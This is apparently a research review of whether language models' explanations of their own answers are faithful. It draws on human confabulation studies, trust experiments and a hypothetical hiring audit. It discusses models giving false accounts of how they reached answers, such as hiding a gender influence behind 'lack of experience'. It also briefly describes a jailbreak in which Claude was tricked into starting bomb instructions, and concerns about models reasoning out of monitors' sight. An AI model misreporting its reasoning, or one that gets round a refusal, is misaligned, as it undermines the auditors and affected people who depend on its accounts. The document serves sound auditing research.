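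Others doubt that AI has beliefs in any meaningful sense. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports this view and adopts the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit" for speech produced with indifference to the truth. Anthropic used the same word for the cosine that Claude made up. But if a model is indifferent to truth because it has no beliefs, then everything it writes is bullshit, including the square root it reported faithfully, and the term would no longer distinguish false accounts from faithful ones.

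The definition of "confabulation" rules out an intent to deceive, which a system with no intentions would automatically lack. It doesn't require the speaker to believe what it says, whereas words such as "sincere" and "honest mistake" assume that it does.

Confabulation has also entered the debate about consciousness. According to narrative theories, conscious experience depends on a story that a mind tells about itself without seeing the processes underneath. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) argues that anyone who takes these theories seriously should look for a narrator that confabulates, and that models with unfaithful reasoning traces have one. It claims only that such models have one of the features these theories require. Other systems can easily have that feature too. A company has such a narrator if its spokesman explains its decisions without knowing how the board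 reached them, but this is no reason to think that the company is conscious.

### A theory of people applied to a model

A shopper might explain her choice with a theory of why people buy things. A model that learned the same theory from human writing would probably make larger errors when using it to explain its own behavior, because the model is built very differently from the people the theory describes.

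This seems likely for claims about process. Claude claimed to have used a calculator, and Gemini claimed to have read a poem aloud. These would be reasonable guesses about a person, but neither model could have done what it claimed. A person who forgets how she worked out a sum may describe the wrong method, but usually one she could have used.

The prediction is weaker for claims about influence. Models learned many of their habits of judgment from human text, so human theories may describe those habits fairly well. Someone who knows nothing about a model can guess that the word "terrible" made it rate a film review as negative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations from an unrelated family of models helped observers predict a model's answers nearly as well as its own explanations did.

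People in Morris and colleagues' studies also reported which attributes mattered to them much more accurately than how they had combined those attributes. To find out whether models make larger errors than people, researchers would have to give both the same choices and score their reports in the same way.

The mismatch may also shrink as models train on more text about how models work. A future model might correctly say that it estimated the size of a sum and looked up the last digit, because it had read about Claude doing so. That explanation would be more accurate than saying it carried the 1, but it would still be based on what the model had read rather than on observing its own computation.

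### What a made-up reason does afterwards

A false reason can influence what the speaker does next. Johansson and colleagues found that a face people had been tricked into accepting could affect their later choices. Cushman notes that people also pick an item more often after choosing it once. However, believing that they chose something may be enough to change people's later choices. Sharot's trick convinced people that they had made a choice, so it can't show whether defending that choice would have changed their preferences further.

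A model's explanation can affect its later answers more directly, because the explanation stays in the context. In Wu's experiments, DeepSeek-R1 was much harder to mislead about its choice when it had written down its reasons. Anthropic also found features that push Claude to stay consistent with a sentence it has begun. In one test, researchers tricked Claude into spelling out "bomb", and it started giving instructions for making one, refusing only after it had finished the sentence.

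That pressure acted within a single sentence, so it isn't evidence that an explanation can affect an answer several messages later. Suppose a model rejects a job candidate because of her degree but says it was because she lacked experience. Researchers could then ask it to rank other candidates, once with the explanation in the context and once with it deleted. If the model gave more weight to experience with the explanation present, the made-up reason would have affected the later ranking.

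A person who comes to value experience in this way may keep doing so for years. A model's weights normally don't change during a conversation, so the effect would end once the explanation left the context, unless the software saved the explanation for later sessions or the developer used the conversation for training.

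## How far to rely on a model's account of itself

A made-up reason can also convince people to accept an answer they would otherwise have checked.

### Explanations and trust in wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 US adults difficult factual questions and showed them answers from a chatbot called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's answers in advance to control which were right and which came with an explanation.

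When Theta was right, adding an explanation raised the share of participants who agreed with its answer from 67.2 to 78.2 percent. When Theta was wrong, agreement rose from 78.2 to 82.8 percent. Agreement with the wrong answers was high even without an explanation because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Participants rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost equally, at 5.52 and 5.51 on a 7-point scale. They were also much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question when they had an explanation.

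The explanations raised agreement with right answers more than with wrong ones, so on these figures they would improve people's overall accuracy whenever the chatbot was right more than about 30 percent of the time. Links to sources worked better against the chatbot's errors. When shown without an explanation, they raised agreement with right answers to 73.4 percent and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2 percent, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.

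Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave five groups of 25 high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek R1. Most of the participants could not solve the problems themselves, and half of the answers were wrong.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found it helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
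|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this only weakly. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the rise in acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2 to 58.0 percent comes from about four judgments, and full traces didn't raise it at all. Wrong answers made up the largest share of accepted answers, 47.3 percent, in the group that saw no explanation.

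The last column is more worrying because participants most often found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written that argument afterwards. They gave the lowest rating to the trace, the only text R1 had produced before answering. A trace may not be faithful either, but these ratings evidently don't measure how closely an explanation is connected to the process it describes.

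### Plausibility and prediction

A more direct test is whether a convincing explanation helps people predict what the model will do next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one example, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

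The researchers collected four explanations for each question, two from each model. People rated how plausible each explanation was, and the researchers measured how often the predictions people drew from it matched the model's answers to related questions. Plausibility and the rate of correct predictions had a correlation of only 0.01 to 0.02. Disagreement among the raters can't explain this, because their plausibility ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38.

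Some explanations are still worse than others. When the researchers made a model argue for an answer it had not chosen, the share of correct predictions fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent. But among a model's ordinary explanations, the more plausible ones were no better a guide to its behavior.

The study also didn't measure how well people would have predicted the answers without an explanation. Hong and Roth (*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 2026) had people and models make predictions before and after seeing an explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes their results as positive, like its own. So explanations can help people predict a model's behavior, even though people can't tell which ones will help by how plausible they sound.

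### The introspection illusion

The psychologist Emily Pronin found that people trust their own introspection but discount other people's. She calls this the introspection illusion. A manager who has hired ten men in a row may search his thoughts, find no prejudice, and conclude that he is fair. If a colleague with the same record says she found no prejudice either, he will probably judge her by her hires.

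Users could accept a model's account of itself as they would their own, or they could check it against the model's record, as they would a colleague's. The ratings in Palod and colleagues' study suggest that many users lean toward accepting it, but those participants were judging solutions to science problems and had no record to check. A better test would show people a hiring decision with the statement "I gave no weight to the applicant's sex", attribute it to either a manager or a model, and ask how biased the decision was.

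Checking what a model did is safer than relying on its account, but ignoring the account altogether would waste information. In Morris and colleagues' studies, people knew more about their own choices than observers who had seen all of those choices.

### Questions to ask a model

The human evidence suggests some practical rules, but not all of them work equally well for models.

One approach is to ask which inputs mattered before asking how the speaker combined them. Morris and colleagues' participants were much better at answering the first question than the second. In *Worth the Weight*, models and 436 people chose between homes that varied on six attributes, then reported how much weight they had put on each. The paper concludes that modern models report these weights accurately. Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 suggests that models, like people, are less reliable when they describe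 how they reached an answer.

This rule has limits for both people and models. In a speed-dating study by the psychologists Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel, what people said they wanted in a partner didn't predict whom they chose. Models' explanations can also be right about one input and misleading about another. When *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compared pairs of breast cancer patients, highly misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common if the patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. A difference in how malignant the tumor was had the largest effect on the models' answers but didn't make such explanations more common.

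Ericsson and Simon's work suggests asking people about their thinking during a task instead of afterwards. For models, the benefit depends on what the user wants to know. Chen, Zhong and colleagues found no clear difference between explanations written before a model's answer and those written after it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the explanations that Qwen 3 models gave to users predicted the models' behavior better than their reasoning traces did, and the traces were about five times as long. But Young's experiments with hints showed that traces often mention an influence that the reply leaves out. A user who wants to predict the model should therefore read the reply, and one who is looking for an undisclosed influence should read the trace as well.

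Asking for reasons can also change the behavior being explained. In a study by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, some people wrote down why they liked or disliked several puzzles before rating them. Their ratings were less closely related to how long they played with each puzzle than other people's ratings were. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that asking a model for an explanation can make its answers less accurate. So it is worth first getting the answer without an explanation, then checking whether it changes when the prompt asks for one.

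Fluency and a confident tone deserve little weight. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on about 65 percent of answers that expressed certainty. Contradictions are more informative, though an explanation without them can still be false. One of Theta's explanations put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7 percent of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3 percent of those whose explanations did not. Only three of the explanations contained contradictions, so some of the difference may be due to the particular questions.

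The last rule is to compare the explanation with an outsider's guess. It also applies well to models, because explanations from an unrelated model were nearly as useful for prediction as a model's own.

### Stated confidence

A model's stated confidence may be a more useful guide to its explanations than a person's. Morris and colleagues found that people who thought they had more insight into themselves were no more accurate about their choices. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, models rated their confidence in each case as high, medium or low. Explanations raised the accuracy of predictions by 11.9 percentage points when confidence was high, 10.2 when it was medium and 4.5 when it was low. For Claude Opus 4.5, the increase was 16.8 points at high confidence and 8.9 at medium. All the proprietary models showed this pattern, but results for the smaller open models were mixed.

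The models were correct less often when they were highly confident (57.3 percent of cases) than when they had low confidence (67.8 percent). They may have been most confident when one feature pointed strongly to an answer, which would also make the answer easier to explain.

The human and model results aren't directly comparable, because people rated their insight in general while models rated particular cases. For now, a low rating from a leading proprietary model is a reason to be more careful with its explanation, but the explanation still needs other checks when the rating is high.

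### A rejected job applicant

In a conference poster, Chen, Zhong and colleagues imagine a model that rejects a 28-year-old woman for an entry-level software job. The model might explain that her programming skills are limited, or that she is a woman. Suppose a model rejects a similar applicant and says she lacks experience. The employer wants to know whether lack of experience was the reason and whether her sex played a part.

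The employer could start by rerunning the application with changed features. Suppose the model rejects the original in 45 of 50 runs. It rejects her in 10 when she has six more years of experience, and in 30 when only the name and pronouns are changed to a man's. Experience did influence the decision, and had the largest effect of the features tested, but the explanation left out the applicant's gender, which raised the rejection rate from 60 to 90 percent. The employer should also change something that ought not to matter, such as the street address, to see how much the rate moves anyway.

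Reruns can miss influences that nobody thinks to test, such as a gap in the applicant's employment or the name of her college. They can also mislead if an edit changes more than the employer intended. A new first name, for example, may suggest a different age or ethnicity as well as a different sex. Reruns also can't show whether this applicant would have been accepted as a man, because the model still rejected the male version most of the time.

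The employer could also show the application and the rejection to an unrelated model and ask it for the reason. If the answer is also "experience", the first model's explanation may still be true, but it adds little to what an outsider could guess. If the second model gives a different reason, the difference is worth testing.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives an example where such a difference mattered. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave a company. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short tenure, while Claude cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the researchers gave the employee a longer tenure and more education, the two models disagreed. All five predictor models predicted a model's new answer correctly after reading that model's own explanation, but incorrectly after reading the other model's.

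However, an outside model is a poor way to find out whether the applicant's sex affected the decision. Both models have probably learned from similar text that experience is an acceptable reason to reject someone and that sex is not, so both could cite experience and leave out the effect of sex.

The employer could also repeat the question, each time in a fresh copy of the conversation that ends with the rejection, so that the model can't copy its earlier reply. Suppose the employer asks 20 times. If the model cites experience 8 times, the applicant's degree 7 times and her cover letter 5 times, a single reply would have given a false impression of certainty. If it cites experience all 20 times, the explanation is stable but could still be wrong, because a model that always used the same theory to make up a reason would also be consistent.

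The employer can learn more by asking a specific question, such as "Would you have rejected her if she were a man?" The answer is a prediction that the employer can compare with the reruns. If the model's answer is yes, but the rejection rate falls by a third when the applicant is a man, the answer was at least misleading. The employer would need to ask this about many applications to learn how far to trust such answers.

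The applicant can't run any of these tests if she only receives a letter saying that she lacks experience. She would have to rely on the employer, or an outside auditor with access to the same model and settings, to run them.

### Whether to use self-explanations at all

Sarkar argues that models cannot explain themselves, which leads to the strictest position, that their explanations should be discarded as evidence of how they reached an answer. Doing so would give up an advantage found in the prediction results, where models' own explanations were slightly more informative than other models' explanations. The practical appeal of the strict position is that it keeps people from being misled by a model's explanations. Agarwal and colleagues don't go that far, but they warn that a doctor who accepts an unfaithful explanation without checking it could choose the wrong treatment.

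Herrewijnen and colleagues accept Sarkar's point about access but still see value in the explanations, which they propose treating as arguments for people to evaluate. For instance, a model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Palod and colleagues' results offer some support for this approach. Participants accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. Another model wrote those arguments, so they can't have helped by revealing R1's reasoning.

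But Herrewijnen and colleagues also say that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and the two claims are hard to reconcile without considering what the explanation is for. A doctor who checks the evidence for a diagnosis doesn't need to know why the model suggested it, but someone auditing the model or contesting its decision needs to know how it reached that decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues list both auditing and contesting decisions as uses for explanations. The employer can check whether the job requires more experience, but that won't show whether the applicant's sex also counted against her in the model's decision.

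*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues for keeping self-explanations and measuring how often they mislead. This is the most defensible of the three positions, provided the measurements come from the task at hand. The paper also tested two models on questions about social stereotypes, using edits written by another model. Explanations from Qwen3-32B gave 9.4 percent of the possible improvement in predictions, and those from Gemma 3 27B gave 2.9 percent, compared with about 35 percent for both models on the main datasets. An employer who relied on the 35 percent figure would badly overestimate what explanations reveal about bias in hiring.

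Even a well-measured error rate is an average. If 7 percent of explanations are misleading, an employer who collects 1,000 of them can expect about 70 misleading ones without knowing which they are. That may be good enough for deciding which applications to rerun, but not for assuring a particular applicant that her sex made no difference. The paper says its measure may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. It also leaves open whether explanations that are informative in ordinary use would still be informative if a model were trying to hide its reasoning.

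Some developers hope to rely less on what models say by reading their activations instead. In one of Anthropic's tests, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with a tool that puts activations into words did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

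According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's researchers worry that reading a model's replies and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their work internally. They found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. But the descriptions from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool contained many false statements. If such a tool indicated that the hiring model was paying attention to the applicant's sex, the employer would still need to change her sex in the application and count the rejections.
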